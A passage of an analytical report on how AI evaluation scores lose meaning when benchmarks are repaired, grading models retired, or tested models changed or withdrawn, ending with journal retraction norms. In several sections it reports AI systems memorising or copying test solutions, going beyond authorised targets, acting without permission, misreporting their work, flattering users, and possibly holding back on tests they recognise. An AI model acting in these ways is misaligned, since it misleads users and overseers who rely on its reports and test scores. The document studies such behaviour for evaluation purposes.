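A publisher can test a link before using it by leaving out each re-tested model in turn, estimating its new score, and comparing the estimate with the measured score. To do this well, the publisher needs results from weak and old models as well as leading ones. METR had good reason to skip models that would not affect the trend, but results from some of them would have helped convert the scores of withdrawn models.

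### Old and new scores in one trend

METR did not convert the missing scores. To estimate a trend from 2019 onwards, it combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. The combined data gave a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old test alone gave.

This agreement is weak evidence that the old and new estimates are on the same scale, because the first three points are identical in both calculations and fix the start of both lines. If those models had also done worse on the new test, the combined line would have been steeper. At 196 days per doubling, there are 12 or 13 doublings between early 2019 and late 2025. Halving the horizons at the start would add one more and shorten the doubling time by roughly two weeks. The real effect may have been smaller, because the earliest models' horizons depend mainly on METR's separate set of short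 tasks, and none of the added tasks came from that set.

The more recent part of the trend did change, with the doubling time from 2023 onwards falling from 165 days on the old test to 131 on the new one, and the doubling time from 2024 onwards falling from 109 to 89. The two tests did not cover exactly the same models, but METR attributes the change to lower estimates for the older models and higher ones for the newer. Combining an old figure for GPT-4 with a new one for GPT-5 therefore gives a growth estimate that matches neither test. In METR's table, GPT-5's horizon is 16 times that of GPT-4 1106 on the old test and 59 times on the new one. Dividing the new GPT-5 figure by the old GPT-4 figure gives 25.

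METR's tracking page lets readers choose between the two series, which preserves the old estimates without mixing them with the new. Keeping every mention consistent is harder. The page's FAQ still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the old estimate; the new one is 3 hours 34 minutes.

### FrontierMath version 2

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Its first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Of the Tier 4 problems, 48 were private and counted towards the published scores. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026 and handled them differently. For one problem, the grader was at fault, so Epoch AI re-marked the stored solutions and credited GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2.

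In the other case the problem statement was wrong, so stored solutions could not be used. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. Each problem is worth about 2 points, so the faulty statement could have shifted the score of a weaker model that was not re-run by at most that much. This repair was efficient, and it leaves a small, known uncertainty in the score of any model that had already been withdrawn.

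The next correction was much larger. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. On 11 May 2026, it reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and promised new scores once human reviewers had finished checking. Version 2 followed on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

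| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| Share of version 1 affected | 43% | 38% |

Epoch AI kept the old scores on a page labelled "v1, old" and linked to it from the new one. But the changelog entry for version 2 is less informative than January's, because it gives the number of corrected and removed problems without naming the models that Epoch AI reran or showing how any model's score or rank changed. Without paired scores, outsiders can't attempt the kind of conversion that is possible with METR's figures. The general limit on the effect of faulty problems doesn't help much either, because 38% of Tier 4 was affected, so a score could move by up to 38 points.

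Some comparisons can hold even with that much uncertainty. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2 of Tier 4, and that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the tier as recently as early 2026. It does not state which version the Opus score comes from, but the date suggests version 1. A score below 10% means that Opus 4.5 solved at most 4 of the 48 private problems. Even if all 4 remained in version 2 and Opus 4.5 could also solve all 12 corrected problems, it would solve 16 of the 41 remaining private problems, or 39%. Other things being equal, Fable 5 would still be almost 50 points ahead.

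Rankings of models with close scores are much less secure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it* reported version 1 scores of 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 19% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17% for GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting. The last two scores differ by one problem. Epoch AI also counted three of Gemini 3 Pro's problems as wrong because the API kept failing, and it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website. Running these models on version 2 could change their order for reasons unrelated to the corrected problems.

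The corrections also affect conclusions that rested on the old scores. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined results from many runs and models, allowed for further attempts, and estimated a cap of 70%. That calculation treats unsolved problems as too hard for the models. But if a problem's statement or answer key was wrong, a model could have failed it however capable it was. Some of the remaining 30% was therefore probably due to errors in the test, and correcting individual models' scores doesn't correct the article's estimate.

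### When a tester abandons the test

OpenAI stopped recommending two programming tests because they had faults. Both tests use changes that programmers made to real software. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature, and hidden checks determine whether its program succeeds. OpenAI had selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 2024, with help from software engineers, to remove bad tasks from an earlier test.

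OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the checks depended on details that the description did not require. One check looked for a function with a particular name, so a program that fixed the problem under another name would fail. In another 26, the checks covered features that were not in the description. One description mentioned only one of the three bugs that the original programmer had fixed, but the checks tested for all three.

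A tester with the stored programs could rewrite many of these checks and mark the programs again. But OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the official solutions or task descriptions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Re-marking cannot fix this, because a memorised program passes the same checks as one the model worked out.

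Faulty tasks lower scores and memorized solutions raise them, so even a rough correction is uncertain. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks. If the leading model solved none of the 82 faulty tasks, it solved 97% of the rest. If it passed 31 of the faulty tasks from memory, it solved only 89% of the rest, and it might have remembered some of those too. OpenAI did not publish corrected scores for earlier models. It stopped reporting results on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

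Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken, and human engineers put the number at 249. The faults again included overly strict checks, but also lenient ones that accepted incomplete work. An independent full audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which is roughly consistent with the agents' count if tasks with lenient checks are excluded.

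The leading score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but only 482 remain without the 249 that the engineers considered broken. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 105 of those broken tasks, or 56 by the agents' count. The score alone doesn't show whether the model passed them through good guesses, lenient checks or memory.

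The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. As with the cheating that METR found, a tester who kept the transcripts could look for such runs and count them as failures.

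OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, but not the scores that it and others had published. Those scores may all be accurate records of how many tasks passed the checks, but they are poor evidence of how many software problems a model can solve, or of which of two models with similar scores is better.

Reproducing a score does not solve this problem. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety checked its set-up by reproducing the results OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. The match is good evidence that the two organisations ran the test in comparable ways, but because they used the same tasks, it doesn't show whether those tasks were sound.

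The general direction of progress is more reliable than the individual scores. The broken tasks alone can't explain the increase from 23.3% to 80.3%, which represents about 417 more tasks solved. Even if all 249 broken tasks were among them, at least 168 were tasks that the engineers had not judged broken. Memory and copying could account for some of those, so 168 doesn't measure improved skill.

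Abandoning a test avoids false confidence in a repaired score, and it is the better choice when nobody can tell how much of the test the models have memorized. But withdrawn models will never have a score on its replacement. Metrics such as METR's keep most of the old tasks, which leaves some basis for comparing withdrawn models with newer ones.

### When the retired model was the judge

If a provider retires the AI model that judges a test's answers, the test has effectively been replaced even if its tasks and the answers stay the same. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) examined this in *CARE-MH* while trying to reproduce three tests of how well models respond to people seeking mental health support.

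The original judges for one of the tests, MentalChat16K, were no longer available, so the researchers replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the providers advised. They gave the new judges the same answers the old ones had graded. Both new judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure. The largest drops were in empathy, active listening and holistic understanding, while scores for safety and open-mindedness changed less.

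Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain these drops. On MentalBench, another of the tests, the original judge GPT-4o was still available, and when it graded the same models again, its scores were almost identical to the published ones. The lower scores on MentalChat16K may mean that the new judges are stricter than people would be, or that the old judges were too generous. Only a comparison with human ratings of the same answers could show which judges are more accurate.

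Replacing the judge can easily distort a leaderboard. Suppose the old judge gave model A 8.0 out of 10 for empathy, and the new judge gives a later model, B, 7.5. B looks worse, but if the new judge would give A's stored answers only 7.2, B is ahead on the current scale. To avoid this mistake, the publisher can have the new judge grade the stored answers of every model on the leaderboard, including withdrawn ones. If the publisher kept the answers, losing the old judge is therefore a much smaller obstacle than losing a tested model.

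If the publisher can't re-mark everything, it might try to convert the old judge's scores by a formula. *CARE-MH* contains a warning about this, from a comparison of two judges that were both still available, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. Both graded the overall quality of answers from the same set of models on a common scale.

| Model that gave the answers | Graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Graded by Llama 3.3 |
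|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.29 | 8.58 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 4.93 | 7.20 |
| Samantha 1.11 | 2.72 | 7.65 |

Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not convert one judge's scores into the other's, because Llama 3.3 scored GPT-4.1 slightly lower than the other judge did and Samantha much higher. The two judges also ranked Mixtral and Samantha in opposite orders, so any formula that preserves one judge's ranking will get at least one of those models wrong. The judges did agree on most broad differences, such as the large gap between the strongest models and LLaMA 2, so an old ranking may still be informative about models that were far apart, even when the scores themselves can't be carried over.

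Replacing a judge can also cause technical faults that look like changes in quality. Some of the replacement models used so much of their output limit on hidden reasoning that they returned incomplete or empty responses, and a tester might have mistaken the missing grades for poor ones. After Sprigler and colleagues raised the limit, fewer than 1% of the judges' responses for each tested model were missing or incomplete.

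Publishers can avoid much of this by choosing an open-weight judge and storing a copy. If a test already depends on a closed judge, publishers should use the notice period before its retirement to have the old and new judges grade the same sample of answers, with human ratings for at least some of them. The sample should include weak answers as well as strong ones, because the judges in *CARE-MH* disagreed most about the weaker models.

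## What does a result still say once the model has been altered or withdrawn?

A result can be superseded when the model changes or is withdrawn, even if the test is sound and still in use. The answer key and the arithmetic may be correct, leaving nothing to re-mark or re-analyse, and people disagree about whether the published figure needs any attention.

On one view, a result is a dated record. "The 20 February snapshot of Heron 2 solved 300 of 400 tasks on 10 March" describes an event, and changing or withdrawing Heron 2 later can't make it untrue. On the other view, readers take a result as a claim about a product. Someone who sees "Heron 2: 75%" assumes that the Heron 2 on sale today is about that good. If it isn't, the figure misleads them unless the publisher has noted the change.

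### Who has to notice the change?

OpenAI mostly treats its published results as dated records. When it opened a separate web page for later figures, it said that "system cards describe safety metrics at launch", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warned that the comparison figures for its older models came from recent snapshots and might differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Two different scores for the same older model may therefore both be correct, because they may come from different snapshots. OpenAI often publishes a further document when it updates a model. For example, its *Deployment safety* lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card for an update of 29 October 2026.

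There are practical reasons not to revise published scores when a model changes or is withdrawn. A benchmark owner who had to revise every score whenever a provider changed a model would never finish, and could not revise the scores of withdrawn models at all. Outside testers often don't know that a model has changed. A score that kept changing would also be no use to anyone who had cited it.

The main support for the product-claim position comes from the places where scores appear. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and noted in the same short list that the product blocks the creation of such attacks for now. OpenAI had said before the launch that its Astra results reflected "Daybreak Blue" access, a special access level,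 and not the default production configuration. The score is useful to someone worried about what the model could do if misused, but a customer who took it as a description of the default product would expect almost the opposite of what they would get.

It is reasonable to blame the reader for a hasty inference from a dated result in an archive. That is harder to justify on a launch page, whose purpose is to get customers to draw conclusions about the product, or when the publisher changed the model, because the publisher knows about the change and the reader doesn't. An independent tester doesn't have that knowledge and can do little more than state the snapshot, the settings and the date.

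The two positions can agree that an old score is true, but they differ over who should find out whether it still applies. The answer depends partly on what the reader wants the score for. A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions needs to know how the current service behaves at the settings it will pay for, so it should treat an old score as a product claim and ask for a fresh test. A researcher trying to explain a published finding needs the score of the exact snapshot, and a figure updated to match today's service would be useless to her. Dated records also suit people who track trends, as long as they decide whether they are charting what existed or what the public could use. Anyone judging a developer needs both a record of what the company tested and knew and a sense of what its announcements led customers to expect.

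### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024, about four months before it released a model of that name. ARC Prize tested the December version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI itself reported a score on FrontierMath.

| Test | Version of December 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
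|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private puzzles | 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit; 87.5% with 172 times as much computation | 41% at low effort; 53% at medium effort |
| FrontierMath | 25.2%, by OpenAI's own test | About 10%, by Epoch AI's test |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the version ARC Prize had tested in December. Every compute setting on sale was smaller than the ones tested. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the public training puzzles and the released version on none. It had also tuned the released version for chat and everyday products. Since all of this changed at once and outsiders can't run the December version, they can't work out how much each change affected the score.

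ARC Prize kept the December 2024 scores, relabelled them as "preview" results, and tested the released model separately. This keeps the original record intact and lets buyers see what the model on sale achieved. The two scores belong at different dates on a chart, because 75.7% is what a system could achieve in December 2024 and 53% is what a customer could get in April 2025.

In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, which made some users suspect it had swapped in a weaker model. ARC Prize tested o3 again and saw no difference in performance. A repeat test like this takes little work and can confirm that a published result still applies to the product, but only until the next change.

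The FrontierMath gap is harder to interpret because the test differed as well as the model. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness, more computation, or a different set of problems. An earlier edition of the test had 180 problems, and the one Epoch AI used had 290. If the newer edition kept all of the older problems, the different problem set can't explain the whole gap. The released model scored 10% on the newer edition, so it solved about 29 problems. Even if all 29 were among the older 180, it would have scored only 16% on the earlier edition. Both published scores also predate Epoch AI's repair of the test in 2026, so neither is a clean measure of mathematical ability.

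At the December announcement, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, disclosed that the figure of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more work on each problem than usual. The company's chart also showed a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later found. So the 25.2% may well have been accurate. A careful viewer could have guessed that the product would do worse, but most people remembered the larger number.

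### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on 5 April 2025, its announcement cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That rating ranked second. But Meta had submitted an experimental version it had tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download. LMArena later added the downloadable version, which entered the rankings in 32nd place.

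Meta can't defend itself with the principle that later changes don't falsify a result, because nothing changed between the test and the release. Both versions existed on the day of the announcement. The rating accurately recorded voters' preference for the experimental version, and the problem was that Meta attached it to the announcement of another model.

Meta had given some indication that the result belonged to another version. LMArena listed the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and a note to Meta's chart mentioned the tuning for conversation. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They changed their policies and published more than 2,000 of the paired comparisons so that outsiders could read the answers. Readers could tell from the word "experimental" that they should be careful, but they needed a score for the downloadable version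 to know how careful. A publisher who marks a result as belonging to another version should therefore put the released version's result next to it if possible.

Meta said the submission was one of many custom variants it tries out, and denied training its models on test sets. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the submission but did not run the Llama team, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit".

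The case also exposes a gap in the dated-record position, because a developer's choice of variant can distort even an honestly dated score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release, though LMArena disputed parts of the paper. Suppose the 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating would then, on average, be about 20 points above that variant's true level through luck alone. Votes collected after the choice would gradually remove this excess. A complete record would therefore include how many variants the developer tried and whether the published score counts the votes it used to choose among them.

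### When a developer fixes what a safety test found

Safety results often go out of date because a developer that finds a weakness before launch will usually try to fix it. If the fix works, the bad result no longer describes the released model, and readers need to know which figures came before the fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. According to the card, as quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A refusal boundary is the line between the requests a model answers and those it declines. The quoted statement doesn't date the adjustment or identify the scores that came before it. A jailbreak score from before the change would probably understate the released model's safety, while a helpfulness score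 might overstate its willingness to help.

SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, tested a model that changed during the evaluation. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants that shared one checkpoint (a saved state of the model's weights) but had different safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio finished its report a week later, four days before the launch.

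OpenAI's biological safeguards work at two levels. The model can refuse a request, and separate classifiers can block it. SecureBio tested both levels with requests for help evading screening.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Response to the screening-evasion requests |
|---|---|
| Early variant, classifiers off | The model rarely refused |
| Updated variant, classifiers off | The model refused every request |
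| Variants with full production safeguards | Refused throughout the assessment |

The early variant was tested before the fix and the updated variant after it. The fix may or may not be the adjustment described in OpenAI's card, since the card refers to resistance to jailbreaks and SecureBio to refusals on one task. A reader who saw only the first row would think that GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever refuses such requests, and one who saw only the last wouldn't know there had been a problem. SecureBio reports the earlier finding, OpenAI's response and the later finding together. OpenAI's correction of Astra's HealthBench scores, described earlier, was different because those figures had been wrong from the start. SecureBio's first finding was right, and deleting it would have removed the best evidence that outside testing had led to an improvement.

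### With safeguards off and with safeguards on

The table also shows why testers need to test with safeguards both on and off. A test with safeguards off measures what the model could do for someone who had stolen the weights, bypassed the filters or obtained special access, while a test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from the service. If the developer adds a classifier, only the safeguards-on result goes out of date. If it retrains the model, both tests may need repeating.

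A test of the full service can miss a weak layer. Suppose the classifiers fail to stop 1% of harmful requests, and the model refuses 95% of those that reach it. If the two layers fail independently, 0.05% of requests succeed. If the model refuses only 5%, 0.95% succeed, 19 times as many. With the weaker model, a test of 100 requests on the full service would still record no successes nearly 40% of the time. Testing with the classifiers off would expose the difference almost immediately. Real layers are unlikely to fail independently, because a trick that gets past the classifiers may also get past the model.

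SecureBio also tested an unreleased variant with neither kind of safeguard. A model that refuses a biology question scores the same as one that can't answer it, so this variant gives a better measure of ability. However, according to passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi suspects that the model held back on the biology tests, and notes that Sequitur Research found large improvements where SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. The two organisations may have used different tests, so the suspicion remains unproven. If it were right, the scores would still accurately record the model's behaviour but would be a weaker measure of its ability.

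Publishers do not always make clear whether each model was tested with or without its safeguards. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported results from a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into that company's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. It is unclear from this wording whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If Astra had them, they may account for some of the improvement. Either way, 48% isn't the rate at which customers using Sol with its safeguards would have seen this behaviour.

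Two results in one system card can also describe different settings. In its card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because that covers the vast majority of usage, and capability assessments at the maximum, to find the upper limit. The safety figures come close to describing how the product behaves in ordinary chats, and the capability figures help people judge the worst case. But a reader can't conclude from them that any one configuration is both that capable and that safe. A customer who uses the highest setting would need safety results at that setting too.

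Refusal results can also depend on who the user is. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two testers could therefore get different refusal rates on the same day if OpenAI had flagged one tester's account. A dated record of a refusal test should include the type of account and, if the tester knows it, any special status.

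Similar names add to the confusion. A week after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI put a third model into ChatGPT, called simply GPT-6.2. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish report, quotes OpenAI's description of it as the version of 23 November. The new model resisted jailbreaks better than the previous chat model but refused slightly more legitimate requests in difficult tests. Readers can't draw definite conclusions about GPT-6.2 Astra from those findings, or about the chat model from SecureBio's, though a search for "GPT-6.2 safety" might return all of them.

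### A rollback, a suspension and a cancelled release

Whether a withdrawal casts doubt on a result depends on why the developer withdrew the model. The following cases had quite different causes.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and on 28 April the company began to restore the previous version. OpenAI later explained that its standard test results had looked good and that a small trial with users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to approve releases did not cover sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

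OpenAI did not publish scores for the update, so there was no figure to mark or retract. Anyone who looked up GPT-4o's safety results during those few days would have found the company's system card from August 2024, which covered an earlier version under the same name. The favourable internal results may all have been correct, because none of them measured the behaviour that went wrong. The faulty version never returned, and outsiders now have mostly saved conversations from it. These are good evidence of how ChatGPT behaved in that period but poor evidence about GPT-4o before or afterwards.

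Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 because of export controls, which gave no reason to doubt its published scores. During the suspension, those scores were accurate records of a model that no customer could use. When the model returned in July with its new classifier, there was again a question of whether the scores described the product customers were using. They were probably still a fair guide for tasks the classifier did not affect, but less so for coding and debugging, where Anthropic had warned of unnecessary blocks. Because that warning was about the service, a reader who found a June score on someone else's leaderboard would not have seen it unless the leaderboard repeated it.

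Vals AI usefully marks its Fable 5 results by giving two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8's substitute answers and one without. Suppose Fable 5 refuses 35% of the tasks in a test and solves 60% of the ones it accepts, and Opus 4.8 solves 40% of the ones Fable 5 refuses. A customer would see 53% of the tasks solved, which is the figure a buyer needs. Someone studying Fable 5 needs to know that it solved 39% of the tasks itself, and that the June service could have scored anywhere from 39% to 74% if it had refused nothing, depending on how Fable 5 would have done on the refused tasks.

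OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company had aimed for an October 2026 release and dropped it because of its own test results. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had or had not done. It was also less likely to give up when a task became difficult, which was an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and the safety problems in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

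OpenAI described these findings publicly without giving figures. The description is enough to explain the decision, but outsiders can't tell from it how often the model overstepped its limits, how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra, or how far below OpenAI's standard it fell. The two positions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the scores should be published. If results matter because customers rely on them, a model with no customers needs no published scores. But a cancelled model's scores are among the most informative if results matter as a record of what developers have built, because they show what led a company to cancel a model.

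Leaving out unreleased models can also distort a trend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, but compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. For instance, it reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test of long professional tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was not released, so a series made only of released models omits it and will look smoother than the actual development. If companies regularly cancel the models that do worst on safety tests, published scores will show steadier safety progress than the companies achieved, even though each score is correct.

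Part of the fault may have persisted. According to the card's summary, as quoted by thezvi, both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. That resembles the poor reporting for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends reported that the company would keep refining the underlying model, so GPT-6.2 Astra may be based on it, though OpenAI may have built it another way. Scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test of honest reporting would show whether OpenAI had mostly repaired the fault by November or had released a model with much the same weakness.

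## Which notice fits which fault?

After deciding that an old result needs attention, a publisher has to choose how to tell readers. Scholarly journals have the most developed rules for this. Many editors follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises them on errors and misconduct. COPE wrote its rules for papers rather than leaderboards and launch pages, so they settle only some questions about evaluation results.

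### What journals require

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) reserve retraction for articles whose content or data are so flawed that readers can't rely on the findings. The flaw may come from honest error, a naive mistake or misconduct, because the purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish the authors. A sign error that invalidates a proof, like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts, would meet this test without any misconduct. The journal's editor makes the final decision and should publish the notice as soon as they are confident of the flaw. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should not delay because the authors are uncooperative or a university hasn't finished its own investigation.

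Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* includes a decision chart by Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society. She based the chart on COPE's guidance, but it is not an official COPE document. Under the chart, an error should get a corrigendum, or correction notice, when it is small, leaves the underlying conclusions intact and is unconnected with misconduct.

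COPE recommends an expression of concern when doubts about an article are serious and credible but the editor lacks the information to choose between correction and retraction, or when settling the matter will take several months. The editor may later correct the article, retract it, or find that it needs no change. If nobody can resolve the doubts, the expression of concern can stay in place permanently.

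These rules fit poorly when an honest error changes a conclusion but is easy to repair. Suppose a script averaged the wrong column, and correcting it lowers the invented Heron 2's score from 75% to 60%, below its main rival's. The error is too large for Inman's definition of a corrigendum, but retraction alone would discard 400 sound answers. Journals can instead retract the paper and replace it with a repaired version. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) lists this among the more complicated cases for publishers.

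NISO, the National Information Standards Organization, leaves it to COPE to advise on when to retract. Its own voluntary recommendations cover how to make a retraction visible. The publisher should put "RETRACTED:" in front of the article's title, with the colon so that the label isn't mistaken for part of a title such as "Retracted Teeth". It should also watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on the first page, make the notice free to read, link the notice and the article in both directions, and inform the databases that hold copies. Where feasible, it should tell the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the article, such as a meta-analysis that used its data.

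For an expression of concern, NISO recommends the same two-way links, but publishers generally don't change the title or add a watermark. Its recommendations don't cover ordinary corrections, though it suggests its minimum standards may be useful for them too.

### Is a failed re-run enough?

COPE's main test for retraction is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. The previous edition of COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2019) gave miscalculation and experimental error as examples of major errors that make findings unreliable. Failure to reproduce a result counts only as evidence and is not one of the grounds in Inman's chart. The strength of that evidence depends on what the critic re-ran.

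Suppose a critic runs the February snapshot of Heron 2 three times with the original tasks, harness and settings, and gets about 40% each time. That is strong evidence against a published 75%, and the editor should ask the authors for their stored programs. The same 40% from the June snapshot would show very little about the February one. When Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat a study of GPT-4's program translation, the result fell between these cases, because their score was much lower but the original paper hadn't named a snapshot. An editor could reasonably ask the original authors which snapshot they used and what records they kept. If they could not answer, an expression of concern might be fair, but a retraction would go beyond the evidence.

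COPE says retraction might be inappropriate when information can't be obtained. The editor can then consider an expression of concern "if warranted". That condition matters because a model's retirement isn't by itself a reason to doubt a result. If it were, journals would need notices for a large share of the biomedical papers that Wolfrath and colleagues surveyed.

Inman's chart does include one ground that looks similar. A journal can issue an expression of concern when authors have breached its policy and can't fix the breach, for example because data they once shared have disappeared. This fits a study whose authors promised to share the model's answers and then lost them, but not a study of a model that its provider shut down, because the authors never controlled the model and could not promise access to it.

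A stricter editor might treat the use of an unrecorded version as a fault in itself. *Scientific Misconduct*, part of the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), allows for retraction over inappropriate methodology. Retraction seems too severe for an undated alias. Many researchers omitted the snapshot, and their results may still support a modest claim about the service in a given month. A correction stating that the authors did not record the snapshot would give readers the information they need.

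COPE's timing for expressions of concern suits papers better than it suits models. If an editor waits several months before publishing one, the model may have been retired by then. When the doubt is about a closed model that still works, there is a good case for publishing sooner, so that other researchers have a chance to collect fresh answers before the shutdown.

### A correction that left the scores alone

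A correction published in February 2026 shows that a notice about a retired model may have little to do with the model itself. *Exploring the Potential of Claude 3 Opus in Renal Pathological Diagnosis* (Li, November 2024) tested Claude 3 Opus on 100 images of kidney tissue from a textbook, asking for a description and a diagnostic impression. Two pathologists scored each answer from 1 to 5. The model averaged 3.86 for fluency but only 1.55 for accuracy and 1.75 for overall clinical value.

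The journal later learned that one of the study's three reviewers worked at the same hospital as most of its authors, which nobody had disclosed. According to *Correction* (2026), the editor in chief reassessed the article and concluded that the reviewer had not unduly influenced its acceptance. The editorial office changed only the conflict-of-interest statement.

Inman's chart lists both compromised peer review and undisclosed major conflicts of interest as possible grounds for retraction, so it was the editor's reassessment that justified the milder notice. Re-running the model could not have helped, because even a perfect match with the published scores would not show how the journal chose its reviewers.

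Claude 3 Opus could still be run when the notice was published, though less easily than before. The editorial office submitted and accepted the notice on 2 December 2025, when the model was in ordinary service. Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026, and the notice appeared on 23 February, when paying users and approved applicants still had access. The 83 days between acceptance and publication exceeded the minimum 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives before retiring a model. If the fault had required a new run, the publication delay could have lasted longer than the time available for it.

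The corrected article still contains a small mistake that anyone can see without access to the model. Li and colleagues write that the model scored above 4 on certain diseases, including a kidney inflammation associated with bacterial endocarditis. In their table, the scores for that disease range from 2.67 to 4.00, with 4.00 only for fluency and 3.00 for accuracy. The text makes the model look more useful for that diagnosis than the table does, and a one-line correction would fix it.

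The journal followed good practice in circulating its notice. The article's record links to the correction, the correction cites the article, and the publisher sent the corrected version to PubMed and the other repositories that held the old one.

### Preprints and conferences

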